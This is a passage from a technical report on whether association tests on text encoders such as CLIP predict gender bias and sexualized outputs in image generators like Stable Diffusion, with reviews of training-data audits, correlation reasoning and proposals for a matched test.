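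Even a matched test might fail to predict sexualized images. Matching worked for coreference, which involves links between occupations and genders, much like whether a nurse in a picture is a woman or a man. Sexualization depends on clothing, pose and framing together, and people judge it from the whole image. In that respect it is more like hate speech, for which even matched scores predicted almost nothing.

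## The view that both follow from the training data

Stable Diffusion's denoiser learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, and OpenAI's CLIP learned from a private collection of the same kind. If web images sexualize women more often than men, CLIP and the denoiser could have learned this pattern independently.

Unlike a sceptic, someone who holds this view can expect association scores to predict outputs across prompts or generators. But they would not expect repairing an encoder to make a generator safer, which the carry-through view implies it would.

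### Gender bias in the data and in the models

Testing this view requires a measure of bias in the data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues produced one for gender in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They recovered 376 million of the collection's 414 million image-text pairs, used an object detector to find people, and kept about 200 million detections large enough to judge. Three multimodal language models labelled the perceived gender of people in a sample of 3 million detections. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 of these, nearly all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used it to label the rest. Two people checked 648 of the labels and found no case in which the classifier had confused a man with a woman.

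The analysis covers more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, the researchers collected the pictures whose captions contain it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. For CLIP, they compared how close the word's embedding is to pictures of women and to pictures of men, and divided the difference by the standard deviation, much as in the association test. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated 742,000 images from prompts like "A picture of a sailor" and calculated the share of women among the images that show one person.

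CLIP's scores correlated with the training data at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which photographs represented women and men. The correlation was highest when the photographs came from LAION. For both versions of Stable Diffusion, the share of women in the generated images correlated with the data at 0.80. A simple count of captions and pictures therefore accounts for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in either model's gender bias, which is strong evidence that the data matter.

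The training data predict how words rank by gender better than they predict the actual shares of men and women in the generated images. For many words whose training pictures mostly show women, Stable Diffusion still generated mostly images of men. The correlation also depends on a wide variety of words. When Girrbach and colleagues looked only at 59 words about crime or 42 personality traits, the correlation between the data and CLIP was positive but low. Prompts about women that differ only in how sexualized the results are would also be a narrow set, so the high overall correlation may not hold for them.

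The researchers also measured bias in different encoders from the one that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 use. The CLIP models they tested come from the OpenCLIP project and were trained on LAION-400M, but Stable Diffusion processes prompts with OpenAI's encoder, which was trained on OpenAI's private data. The correlations therefore fit two explanations. Stable Diffusion's images might follow LAION because the denoiser was trained on LAION directly, or OpenAI's data might have much the same biases as LAION and the encoder might have passed them on.

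An earlier audit, *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), examined 1.8 million LAION training images of about 150 occupations, the OpenAI CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, and that generator's own images. All three showed gender stereotypes. In the encoder, images of men were closer to science and engineering, and images of women to the arts and caregiving, with effect sizes of about 0.6. The generated images were more biased than the training images for 56% of occupations, about equally biased for 22% and less biased for 22%. The researchers could not attribute these differences to a particular component, partly because CLIP was trained on a different dataset. They tested CLIP on broad fields rather than individual occupations, so their results don't give a correlation between the encoder's bias and the images' bias either.

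### How a shared cause produces a correlation

Suppose that, over a set of words, an encoder's scores and a generator's outputs each correlate at 0.80 with the data. How strongly should they correlate with each other? Let D be the bias in the data for a word, E the encoder's score and S the generator's output, all scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One can split E and S into a part that follows the data and a remainder:

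$$E = aD + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u, \qquad S = bD + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,v$$

Here a and b are the correlations with the data, and u and v are the remainders, which are uncorrelated with D. The correlation between the encoder and the output is then

$$r_{ES} = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\; r_{uv}$$

With a = b = 0.80, the correlation between the encoder and the generator is 0.64 + 0.36 r_uv, where r_uv is the correlation between their remainders. If they share nothing except the data, r_uv is zero and the correlation is 0.64. Depending on r_uv, it can be anything from 0.28 to 1.

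So an encoder's score could correlate at 0.64 with the images of a generator that doesn't contain that encoder. A study would need only 17 prompts to detect such a correlation reliably, according to the formula for statistical power, and researchers might well take the correlation as proof that bias carries through from the encoder to the images.

The same correlation could also arise if the encoder reproduced the data's bias exactly and were the only route by which that bias reached the images. If noise in the association test limited its correlation with the encoder's true bias to 0.80, and the images also correlated at 0.80 with that bias, the test score and the images would again correlate at 0.64. We therefore cannot tell from a correlation of 0.64 whether the encoder contributes all of the images' bias or none of it.

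A correlation well above 0.64 would be more informative, because it would mean that the encoder and the images share something beyond the measured bias in the data. Even a correlation that high could mislead, since a count of captions and pictures is an imperfect measure of what models learn. If the measure of the data has a reliability of 0.9, a shared cause alone would produce a correlation of 0.64/0.9, or 0.71. Girrbach and colleagues point out that their count misses indirect associations, where a word acquires a gender association from other words that often appear with it. Both models could learn these from the same captions.

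Girrbach and colleagues correlated each model with the data but did not correlate the models with each other. They have released the generated images, so someone could score OpenAI's encoder on the same words and calculate the missing correlation. That would be useful, but only an intervention on the encoder could establish causation.

### How much the choice of dataset matters

If bias comes from the data, encoders trained on different datasets should differ in bias more than encoders of different designs. Ghate and colleagues found this in their study of 131 CLIP models, which covered 26 datasets, 55 architectures and sizes from 102 million to 5 billion parameters. In a regression on the effect sizes of all 26 association tests, the dataset was a significant predictor, but architecture, model size and the number of training pairs were not.

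The baseline was CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs whose curators had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on OpenAI's data had effect sizes 0.35 higher on average than models trained on CC12M, and those trained on LAION had effect sizes 0.33 higher. The largest increase, 0.61, was for datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality, meaning that models trained on the selected pairs do better at tasks such as recognizing objects. This filtering does not aim for a balanced portrayal of people, and it seems to have strengthened the associations.

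Stronger associations don't always mean more prejudice, however. The regression combines tests about people with tests of whether models associate pleasantness more with flowers than insects and more with musical instruments than weapons. Better models tend to score higher on the flower and instrument tests, so some of the increase from filtering may reflect better models. The results also depend on whether the test uses pictures or text. The models associated pleasantness more with older people in tests that used only pictures, but more with younger people in tests that used only text. Training on one dataset can therefore give a model's image and text encoders opposite biases.

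The similar figures for OpenAI's data and LAION suggest that models learn much the same associations from different collections of web images. That would help explain how an encoder trained on one collection could predict the images of a generator trained on another. But all these tests concern pleasantness, and sexual content may be different. When Kazemi and colleagues used women's names as prompts, OpenAI's model produced far more flagged images than the two models trained on LAION data.

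The two collections are also connected more directly, through filtering. LAION-400M's curators kept an image-text pair only if its embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They lowered the threshold to 0.28 for LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, cites hypothetical examples in which a misogynist description would pass the filter and a reasonable one would fail. If CLIP rates sexual captions as a better match for pictures of women, more of those pairs end up in the denoiser's training data.

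CLIP can therefore affect Stable Diffusion's images through the training data as well as by encoding the prompt. Its bias could have influenced which images the denoiser was trained on, and replacing the encoder in the finished generator would not undo that. This makes it harder to treat the training data as a cause independent of the encoder.

### Sexual content in the training data

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, were among the first to audit LAION-400M. They used its search page to look for words such as "Asian", "Indian" and "aunty", and got pornographic images. The search ranked images by CLIP similarity, so the results could have reflected CLIP's bias rather than the contents of the dataset. They therefore also searched all the captions for three words, and counted how many of the matches had a caption or web address containing one of seven terms such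 as "porn", "sex" and "hot".

| Word in the caption | Captions found | With one of the seven terms |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% |

These shares are remarkably high, given that LAION's curators had estimated that less than 1% of the collection was not safe for work (NSFW), but they are rough. If the search matched parts of words, a search for "hot" would also have counted every "photo" and "hotel". LAION's own label, which the curators computed with CLIP, marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" pairs as NSFW. Birhane and colleagues see this as a sign that the label is unreliable, but the list of terms may also have caught many innocent pairs.

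The audit doesn't compare these counts with counts for men, such as the same terms for "Latino" or "monk", so it doesn't measure a gender gap. Its results are consistent with the high sexualization scores that Ghosh and Caliskan found for women from Latin America and India, although "Desi" has the higher share in the data and Latin American women had the higher scores in the images.

Later audits looked for hateful captions. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues used a hate speech classifier, which flagged about 0.6% of 3.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M and 0.7% of 12.8 million from LAION-2B. Some hateful captions remained even after the researchers excluded pairs whose pictures looked unsafe. Girrbach and colleagues ran the same classifier on all of LAION-400M and found more hateful captions with pictures of women than with pictures of men. Many of the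 high-scoring captions were sexual. This is some evidence of a gender gap in sexual captions, but the classifier is designed to detect hatred of women and immigrants, so one would expect it to flag more captions about women.

*SoUnD Framework* (2023), by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, examined which topics appear alongside words for sexual identities in LAION-400M captions. Pornography and other sexual topics were prominent for many of these identities. Even for "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was a category of pornography. Sexualization in the data therefore goes beyond the difference between women and men, as it does in the generated images of nonbinary people that Dinkar and colleagues studied.

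These audits make a shared cause plausible, but the encoder and the denoiser may learn from different kinds of image-caption pairs. CLIP can learn to associate ordinary pictures of women with sexual language if such pictures often have sexual captions. Birhane and colleagues found a category of harmless images with captions of this kind. A denoiser could learn to produce sexualized images from ordinary prompts by training on sexualized pictures with ordinary captions. Both kinds of pair may be more common for women than for men, but a dataset could have many of the first kind and few of the second. An encoder trained on that dataset would have a high association score, but a generator trained on it might produce few sexualized images.

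### Repeating the analysis for sexual associations

No study found for this report repeats the analysis by Girrbach and colleagues with sexual associations instead of gender. Researchers could run an NSFW classifier on the 742,000 images already released and compare how often it flags images of women for each word. They would also need to know how often each word's training images are sexualized.

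That second measurement requires care, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar showed in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images with the share in LAION pictures whose captions mention the occupation. The generated images were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even split, so the generator seemed to amplify the bias considerably. But captions often mention gender when it is unexpected, as they did for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. When they restricted the comparison to captions that resemble the prompts and don't mention gender, the difference fell to 4.4 points.

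For sexualization, the same problem could make a generator look better than it is. Some captions that mention nurses are for costumes or pornography and have openly sexual wording. An ordinary prompt like "a photo of a nurse" resembles the other captions. If a researcher counted both kinds, the training data might look more sexualized than the generator's output, and the generator would seem to reduce the bias. The relevant number is the share of pictures that are sexualized even though their captions have no sexual wording, and none of these audits measured it.

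### An experiment that varied the training images

In *No Safe Dose*, the closest study to a sexual version of this analysis, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on up to 8.6 million images, varying the share of unsafe ones from 0% to 9.6%. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and hate. The researchers then generated images from 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 safe prompts.

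As the share of unsafe images in the training data rose, so did the share of generated images that were unsafe, from 16.6% when the classifier had flagged no training images to 26.4% at the highest level. Nudity and sexual content responded most strongly of the nine categories. Only the training data changed, so this is good evidence that the data caused the increase. The flagged images don't explain all the unsafe outputs, because the generator still produced some when trained without them.

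The researchers also repeated two of the training runs with text encoders other than the default, T5-Gemma, which comes from a language model. One of these was Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned to treat unsafe texts like harmless ones.

| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, 0% unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, 1.2% unsafe training images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
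| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Removing the unsafe images lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points with every encoder, and replacing CLIP with Safe-CLIP lowered it by about 5 points with either dataset. So the encoder affects the rate even when the generator's training data stay the same, which the training-data view in its pure form can't explain. However, 90% of the prompts were written to elicit unsafe content, and Safe-CLIP specifically alters the embeddings of such prompts.

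The safe prompts are more relevant to whether ordinary prompts produce sexualized images. About 1% of the images from these prompts were unsafe, whatever the share of unsafe training images, and the researchers attribute even that 1% to classifier errors. This counts against the idea that explicit training images lead models to produce explicit images from ordinary prompts. But with 1,000 safe prompts per model, the study could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 2.7%. It also did not separate the results by gender, so it could have missed a higher rate for women.

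The training images came from other image generators and may include fewer sexualized pictures with innocent captions than the web does. When Friedrich and colleagues trained on 1.5 million real web photographs, none of them flagged as unsafe, 23.1% of outputs overall were unsafe, compared with 16.6% for synthetic images. A classifier for unsafe content may also fail to flag a revealing outfit or suggestive pose that people would call sexualized. The study therefore doesn't contradict the high rates that Wolfe and colleagues found for girls in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

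### Consequences for forecasting and repair

If the training data are the only connection, an association score can still help with forecasting, but counting the data directly should work better. In the example with two correlations of 0.80, the data explain 64% of the variation in the output and the encoder's score explains 41%. Anyone can count the contents of LAION-400M, but the training data of OpenAI's CLIP and most commercial generators are private. For those models, an encoder's score could substitute for an audit of the data.

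The association score works as a substitute only if the encoder and the denoiser learned from similar images. If a developer removed sexual images from the denoiser's training data but kept an old encoder, the generator's output could change a great deal while the score stayed the same. A forecast based on earlier generators would then overestimate the new generator's risk of producing sexualized images.

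The training-data view implies that developers should fix the images and captions used to train the denoiser, because an encoder with a better bias score would leave the denoiser's own associations in place. But developers may have to fix the encoder too. *No Safe Dose* found that the choice of text encoder still affected the rate of unsafe outputs after every flagged image had been removed from the training data.

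Díaz and colleagues warn that filtering LAION-400M for sexual content could remove nearly half of the examples for some identity terms, and that developers may then have to add other pictures of the groups those terms describe. They also suggest keeping the sexual material and tagging it in the captions. A denoiser trained on these captions could learn to associate sexual images more with the tag, which ordinary prompts would not contain, and less with words like "woman" or "Latina".

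## Whether the test reads the embeddings that the generator uses

An association test that measures the wrong vectors can miss what an encoder contributes to an image. Wolfe and colleagues compared photographs to sexual descriptions, which requires both of CLIP's encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains only CLIP's text encoder, and its denoiser uses that encoder's output in a different form than association tests do.

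### One prompt through both routes

Suppose someone types "a photo of a nurse". CLIP's text encoder splits this into five tokens, one per word, and adds a marker at each end. Its input has 77 positions, so padding fills the other 70. For each position, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 computes a vector of 768 numbers.

An association test uses only the pooled embedding, which CLIP gets by multiplying the vector at the end marker by one more matrix.

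Stable Diffusion 1 uses all 77 token vectors and skips CLIP's final projection. Because cross-attention weights each token separately, the vector for "nurse" can directly affect the figure and its clothing, regardless of the pooled embedding.

CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each of the 77 vectors depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The vectors for the start marker and "a photo of a" are therefore the same whether the next word is "nurse" or "surgeon". The other 72 vectors differ, including those for the padding. Because the padding comes after the prompt, its vectors can also carry whatever CLIP associates with nurses.

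The pooled embedding is still related to what the denoiser receives, since it comes from one of the 77 vectors. If it lies close to sexual texts, the other vectors may carry a similar association. But an association could be strong in the vector for "nurse" and weak in the vector for the end marker, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have compared these two vectors for sexual associations.

Even a test of all 77 vectors would leave out the matrices that the denoiser applies to them. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first for an ordinary scene and the second for undress. A prompt about a woman has the vector (1, 0.5) and a text about undress has (0, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.45. If the denoiser's matrix shrinks the second number to a tenth, the cosine falls to 0.05. If the matrix multiplies that number by ten, the cosine rises to 0.98. Two generators with the same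 frozen encoder could differ this much, even though the encoder's association score would be the same for both.

### CLIP as a target

*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses CLIP differently. The program starts from a random image. At each step, CLIP's image encoder embeds the current image, and the program changes the image slightly to reduce the angle between its embedding and the prompt's. A single image gives an unreliable signal, so the program crops, flips, recolors and otherwise alters many copies of it and averages the results. It repeats this step 400 times.

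In this process, CLIP's associations between images and texts directly affect the image. If CLIP rates a picture of an undressed woman as a better match for "a photo of a woman" than a picture of a clothed woman, each step tends to push the image towards undress. In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, CLIP encodes the prompt once, and the denoising does not use CLIP's image encoder.

The test by Wolfe and colleagues fits VQGAN-CLIP better, but it measures how well sexual texts match ordinary pictures, whereas VQGAN-CLIP starts with an ordinary text and searches for the picture that matches it best. A test that matched this process would use ordinary prompts as its targets and pictures of undressed and clothed people as its attributes.

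An association test can give different results depending on whether images or words represent the groups. In Ghate and colleagues' study of 131 CLIP models, the average effects for race and age matched the usual human bias when words represented the groups and images represented pleasantness, but were the reverse of that bias when images represented the groups and words represented pleasantness. Part of the difference may come from the materials, because a name and a photograph convey different things about a person. The same problem would arise in a sexual-association test.

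### Inverting CLIP

The study by Kazemi and colleagues is the best evidence on what happens when CLIP serves as a target. To invert CLIP means to search for an image whose embedding matches a given text. Starting from random noise, the researchers looked for the image x that maximizes

$$\cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) + \mathrm{Reg}(x)$$

Here T is the text encoder, p the prompt, V the image encoder and A a random alteration of the image, such as a rotation or a color change. Reg(x) discourages meaningless noise, partly by penalizing abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. Each image took 3,400 steps, during which the resolution rose from 64 to 224 pixels.

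As reported earlier, Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged many more images made from women's names than from men's. The counts out of 100 images for each name with the three CLIP models also show how much a single prompt's result depends on the encoder.

| Celebrity | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 94 | 53 | 43 |
| Woman B | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Woman C | 80 | 29 | 11 |
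| Woman D | 60 | 20 | 7 |
| Woman E | 9 | 50 | 6 |
| Man A | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Man B | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Man C | 9 | 19 | 25 |
| Man D | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Four of the women rank in the same order with all three models, which suggests that the models learned something similar about them. But Woman E's count is 9 with OpenAI's model and 50 with the LAION-400M model. With the LAION-2B model, Man C has a higher count than four of the five women. Across the nine names, the correlations between the models' counts are only 0.49 to 0.60. A score from one CLIP model is therefore a poor substitute for a score from the generator's own CLIP model, even if both have the same architecture.

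Celebrity names are also unusual prompts, because the web may hold many revealing pictures of one actress and few of another. Kazemi and colleagues also tried some ordinary prompts, but they give examples instead of counts. The filter flagged images made from "The map of the African continent" and "A scientist conducting groundbreaking research". For "a successful female student in university", the researchers noticed bras or partial nudity in many of the images. A sexual-association score should predict this kind of output, so a count would have been useful.

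The researchers warn that behavior found by inversion may not appear when CLIP is used for other tasks. This warning applies to Stable Diffusion because sexual content in an inverted image can come from the image encoder. That may have happened with the flagged landscapes mentioned earlier, since the words nearest to their prompt were harmless. Stable Diffusion never matches an image to CLIP's vector, so it would not pick up sexual content that way.

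Inversion also showed that CLIP's pooled embedding can represent the words in a prompt but lose which adjective describes which noun. From "A big dog chasing a small kitten", inversion produced a picture of a big kitten chasing a small dog. A sexual-association test should therefore avoid attributes such as "a woman who is not undressed", which CLIP may place close to "undressed".

### Text and images within one CLIP model

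If CLIP's two encoders had the same biases, a test with photographs would still be a reasonable guide to the text encoder. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, checked this for six kinds of social bias by running one set of association tests only on texts and another only on images.

CLIP's image embeddings significantly associated men with careers and women with family, while the significant biases in its text embeddings concerned race and the association of gender with science. The effect for gender and science was large and negative in text but small, positive and not significant in images. Going by the order in which the researchers list their categories, the negative sign means the text encoder placed women closer to science and men closer to the liberal arts.

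The difference in strength is more certain than the difference in sign, because a small effect that isn't significant could really be zero or slightly negative. The text and image tests also used different materials, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, testing only the images would have missed the strong bias in the text encoder, which is the part of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses.

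The mismatch also makes bias harder to remove. An earlier method, CLIP-clip, finds the positions in the image embeddings that carry the most information about gender and deletes those positions from both image and text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues applied it to several CLIP models and measured how far search results for faces favored one gender. In one test, this skew fell from 0.185 to 0.097 for ViT-L/14 but rose from 0.138 to 0.253 for ViT-B/32. They attribute such unreliable results to the method's assumption that text and image biases occupy the same positions.

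Kazemi and colleagues' word lists include a small example that concerns sexual content. Many of the words nearest to Woman A's name were sexual, and "sexy" was the fourth. The list for a photograph of her began with "eyes", followed by a mixture of first names and words such as "lips", "actress" and "cute". The explicit words came further down, perhaps because the picture was a close-up. But a test based on that photograph would have underestimated how sexual the encoding of her name is, and a user of Stable Diffusion types the name.

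These results don't show whether CLIP's text encoder sexualizes women more or less than its image encoder does. The scores from Wolfe and colleagues can't show this either, because the cosine similarity between a photograph and a sexual description depends on both encoders.

### Gender at each stage from prompt to image

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, measured the text encoding that the denoiser receives, without using photographs. They took captions containing the word "person" or "people" and made two more versions of each, one about women and one about men. They also had ChatGPT write prompts about professions. They generated images from all three versions with the same random noise, then compared the neutral version with the other two at three stages: the encoded prompt, the latent after the last denoising step, and the finished image.

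The table shows average cosine similarities for 418 captions with five random seeds each. In each cell, the first number compares the neutral version with the one about women, and the second compares it with the one about men. The researchers used several measures for the finished images, and the table gives the one based on CLIP's image encoder.

| Generator | Encoded prompt | Final latent | Finished image |
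|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909, 0.931 | 0.770, 0.798 | 0.794, 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980, 0.982 | 0.767, 0.790 | 0.797, 0.817 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980, 0.982 | 0.755, 0.782 | 0.805, 0.820 |

At every stage, "person" is closer to "man" than to "woman". The researchers found a bias in the same direction with their other captions and with the prompts about professions. They concluded that the bias begins in the text embedding and persists through generation. The biases in the encoder and the images had the same direction, as the carry-through view predicts.

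The size of the bias matched less well, as the encoder with the much larger bias led to only slightly more bias in the final latents. The two similarities for the encoded prompt differ by 0.022 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and by 0.002 in 2.0. For the final latents, they differ by about the same amount in both, 0.028 and 0.023. Cosines from different encoders may have different ranges, so a relative comparison is fairer. With distance defined as 1 minus the cosine, the encoded neutral prompt is 32% further from the women's version than from the men's in 1.4, and about 11% further in 2.0. For the final latents, the figures are 14% and 11%.

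A comparison of only two encoders is not strong evidence against a link between how biased the embeddings are and how biased the images are. It also can't show how much of the images' bias comes from the encoder, since a denoiser trained mostly on pictures of men might draw "a person" as a man even if the encoding were neutral.

The study's analysis of objects comes closer to measuring sexualization. Wu and colleagues generated images from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described men or women. They ran an object detector on the images and calculated, for each object, the share of its appearances that came from prompts about men. In the images Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from one set of captions, the share for bikinis was 0.01, so about 99 of every 100 bikinis came from prompts about women.

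Bikinis are women's clothing, so a large difference is no surprise, and a bikini in a beach scene isn't necessarily sexualized. A fairer comparison would also count men in swimming trunks. But the researchers used the cross-attention weights to trace how such objects got into the picture. They called an object "implicitly guided" if the prompt didn't mention it but at least 70% of its area lay in a region that cross-attention linked to a word in the prompt. Bikinis were among the implicitly guided objects that appeared more often for women.

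The denoiser can add revealing clothing in parts of the image where it is responding to a word that doesn't mention clothing, such as "woman" or "beach". The association could come from the word's vector or from what the denoiser learned to do with that vector. An association test on pooled embeddings can't distinguish these possibilities, but a test on token embeddings could at least show whether the word's vector is associated with undress.

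### Text encoders in newer generators

A CLIP score becomes less relevant when developers add other encoders or replace CLIP. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, names CLIP and T5 as typical text encoders and describes them as the first point where bias can enter a generator. Some newer generators use large language models instead.

| Generator | Text encoder | What CLIP contributes |
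|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | All token embeddings |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | All token embeddings |
| SDXL | Two CLIP models | All token embeddings and a pooled embedding |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Two CLIP models and T5 | Some token embeddings and pooled embeddings |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 | One vector for the whole prompt |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral Small | Nothing |

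Wu and colleagues give the encoders for the first two rows. The entry for FLUX.2, a family of open models from Black Forest Labs, comes from the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*, which says that Mistral Small improves the understanding of complex prompts. Zhong and colleagues note that video generators also vary, using CLIP, T5 or both.

A score from ViT-L/14 at least measures the encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. Stable Diffusion 2 should be tested with a score from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, and it takes its token embeddings from that encoder's second-to-last layer. Woman E's counts suggest that a score from OpenAI's CLIP may reveal little about Stable Diffusion 2.

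The denoisers in SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 receive both pooled and token embeddings, so an association in the pooled embedding can influence the whole picture. But FLUX.1's token embeddings come from T5, so a test of CLIP leaves out the part of the encoding that distinguishes one word from another. For FLUX.2, a CLIP score can only be indirect evidence about biases that are common in web data.

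The most popular open models change quickly. In mid-2026, the top three open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks generators by blind votes on their images, were Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 and ERNIE Image. By the autumn, Artificial Analysis had added newer models such as HunyuanImage 3.5 and Qwen-Image-2.1. The rankings don't list text encoders, so anyone applying an association score has to check each model's components first.

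The test by Wolfe and colleagues can't be run on T5 because T5 has no image encoder, but a text-only version is possible. Ghate and colleagues describe the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which was designed for language models and compares sentences about social groups with sentences about concepts. Few published studies seem to have run this kind of test on the non-CLIP encoders inside image generators, and even fewer seem to have tested them for sexual associations.

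Running an association test on T5 or Mistral Small would also require the tester to choose how to get a single vector from each text. CLIP is trained to produce a pooled embedding for comparison by cosine similarity, but T5 and Mistral Small produce only a vector for each token. Averaging those vectors could give different scores from using the vector for one word. Delobelle and colleagues found that results for BERT depended on whether they used the vector for the sentence or for the word.

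### A matched test

A test matched to a generator would use that generator's encoder and the vectors its denoiser receives. It would compare texts with other texts, because the denoiser receives no photographs. Its targets would be the prompts, and its attributes would contrast descriptions of visible undress or sexual poses with descriptions of clothed people in ordinary poses.

The attributes used by Wolfe and colleagues, such as "person to kiss" and "person to be intimate with", describe what someone might do with a person, not what a picture shows. Their instructions for rating the generated images are a better starting point. The raters counted an image as sexualized if, for example, it left out the person's face to frame the body, or showed someone lying on a bed with bare skin visible. A tester could turn these criteria into texts.

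For a prompt p, the score has the same form as the single-target association described earlier:

$$s(p) = \mathrm{mean}_{u \in U}\, \mathrm{sim}(E(p), E(u)) - \mathrm{mean}_{c \in C}\, \mathrm{sim}(E(p), E(c))$$

U contains the sexualized versions of the prompt, C contains the clothed versions, and E gives the token embeddings. The function sim measures how similar two sequences of vectors are, for example by averaging the cosines between vectors for matching words. A positive score means the ordinary prompt is closer to its sexualized versions than to its clothed versions.

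In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector for "nurse" is identical in "a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a nurse in underwear" and "a photo of a nurse in uniform". Comparing these vectors would always give a score of zero. If the description comes first, as in "an undressed nurse" and "a uniformed nurse", the vector for "nurse" can reflect it. The two descriptions should also have the same number of tokens, so that the words after them stay in the same positions.

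A stricter version of the test would multiply the token embeddings by the denoiser's cross-attention matrices before comparing them. It would no longer measure the encoder alone, but it could give different scores to two generators that share an encoder. It would still be an intrinsic measure, since it doesn't require any generated images. Stable Diffusion 1 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with its own matrices, so the tester would have to average the scores across layers or report them separately.

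Some studies of gender and occupations come close to this design. Zhong and colleagues compared neutral prompts with male and female versions of the same prompts, using only CLIP's text encoder. They also checked 200 videos for each of four occupations and found that the people shown consistently had the gender named in the prompt. The distance measure in *LightFair* fits this design less well because it compares prompts with CLIP embeddings of generated images.

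A sexual version would need the same kind of check. A generator may not draw undressed people even when a prompt asks for them, perhaps because its developers removed such images from the training data. In that case, closeness to "undressed" may have no effect on its output. The tester would also have to run every comparison for men, since "undressed" might move the encoding of any person in much the same direction.

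The test would also need to use several wordings. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the words and images for pleasantness with ones that people had rated, the variance of the effect sizes in text-only tests fell by 34%, so the choice of words seems to have caused much of the earlier variation between models and tests. There is no standard list of words for undress or sexual poses, so a tester would first need to have people rate candidate words.

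The same test would work for T5 and Mistral Small because it needs only text. The raw scores would not be comparable between encoders whose cosines have different ranges, but within one generator, a researcher could use them to rank hundreds of ordinary prompts by how strongly their encodings are associated with undress. The researcher could then generate images from those prompts and check whether the higher-ranked ones produce more sexualized images.

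## How much the later stages change the output

Even a test that uses the exact vectors the denoiser receives measures only the start of image generation. The denoiser adds what it has learned from its own training images, and a guidance setting controls how strongly it follows the prompt. Developers may also filter the training data, tune the generator on human preferences, rewrite the user's prompt or block finished images. Two products with the same encoder can differ in all these ways.

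### What the denoiser adds

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, tried to measure how much gender bias enters in the stages after the text encoder. They used Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 to make images of 28 subjects, such as nurses, rugby players and people using hair driers, with 20 images per subject from each generator. The prompts didn't mention gender. Half of the subjects are typically male and half typically female.

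For each subject, the researchers used CLIP to calculate two association scores. The text score T compares the subject's name with words like "he" and "she". The image score I compares the generated images of the subject with generated images of men and women. They call the difference in strength diffusion bias:

$$\delta = \big|\,|I| - |T|\,\big|$$

δ is zero when the images lean towards a gender as strongly as the text does. It averaged 0.01 for typically male subjects and 0.05 for typically female ones with both generators. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the diffusion process itself contributes to bias.

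They also calculated an amplification ratio, which compares text-to-image associations with the text score. It averaged 10 or more for typically female subjects. For typically male subjects, it averaged 1.5 in DALL·E 2. The paper's summary gives an average of 3.15 for Stable Diffusion 2, but the individual values average 1.7 and none is above 2.87. The highest ratio, 26, was for gymnastics, mainly because the text score, which is the denominator, was close to zero. The text score alone would have given almost no indication that the images of gymnasts would lean female.

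Neither measure shows the direction of a change. If the text leans male by 0.04 and the images lean female by 0.04, δ is zero even though the bias has reversed. A δ above zero can also mean that the denoiser weakened the bias. The researchers calculated every score with OpenAI's CLIP models, but Stable Diffusion 2 uses an OpenCLIP encoder, so its T doesn't measure the encoder that processed the prompts.

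A similar comparison for sexualization would need text and image scores for undress, calculated separately for women and men. Comparing the size and sign of these scores could show whether the denoiser strengthened, weakened or reversed the encoder's association.

### Guidance strength

Most diffusion models don't simply follow the denoiser's estimate for the prompt. At each step the denoiser makes one noise estimate for the prompt y and another for an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

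$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon(y) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

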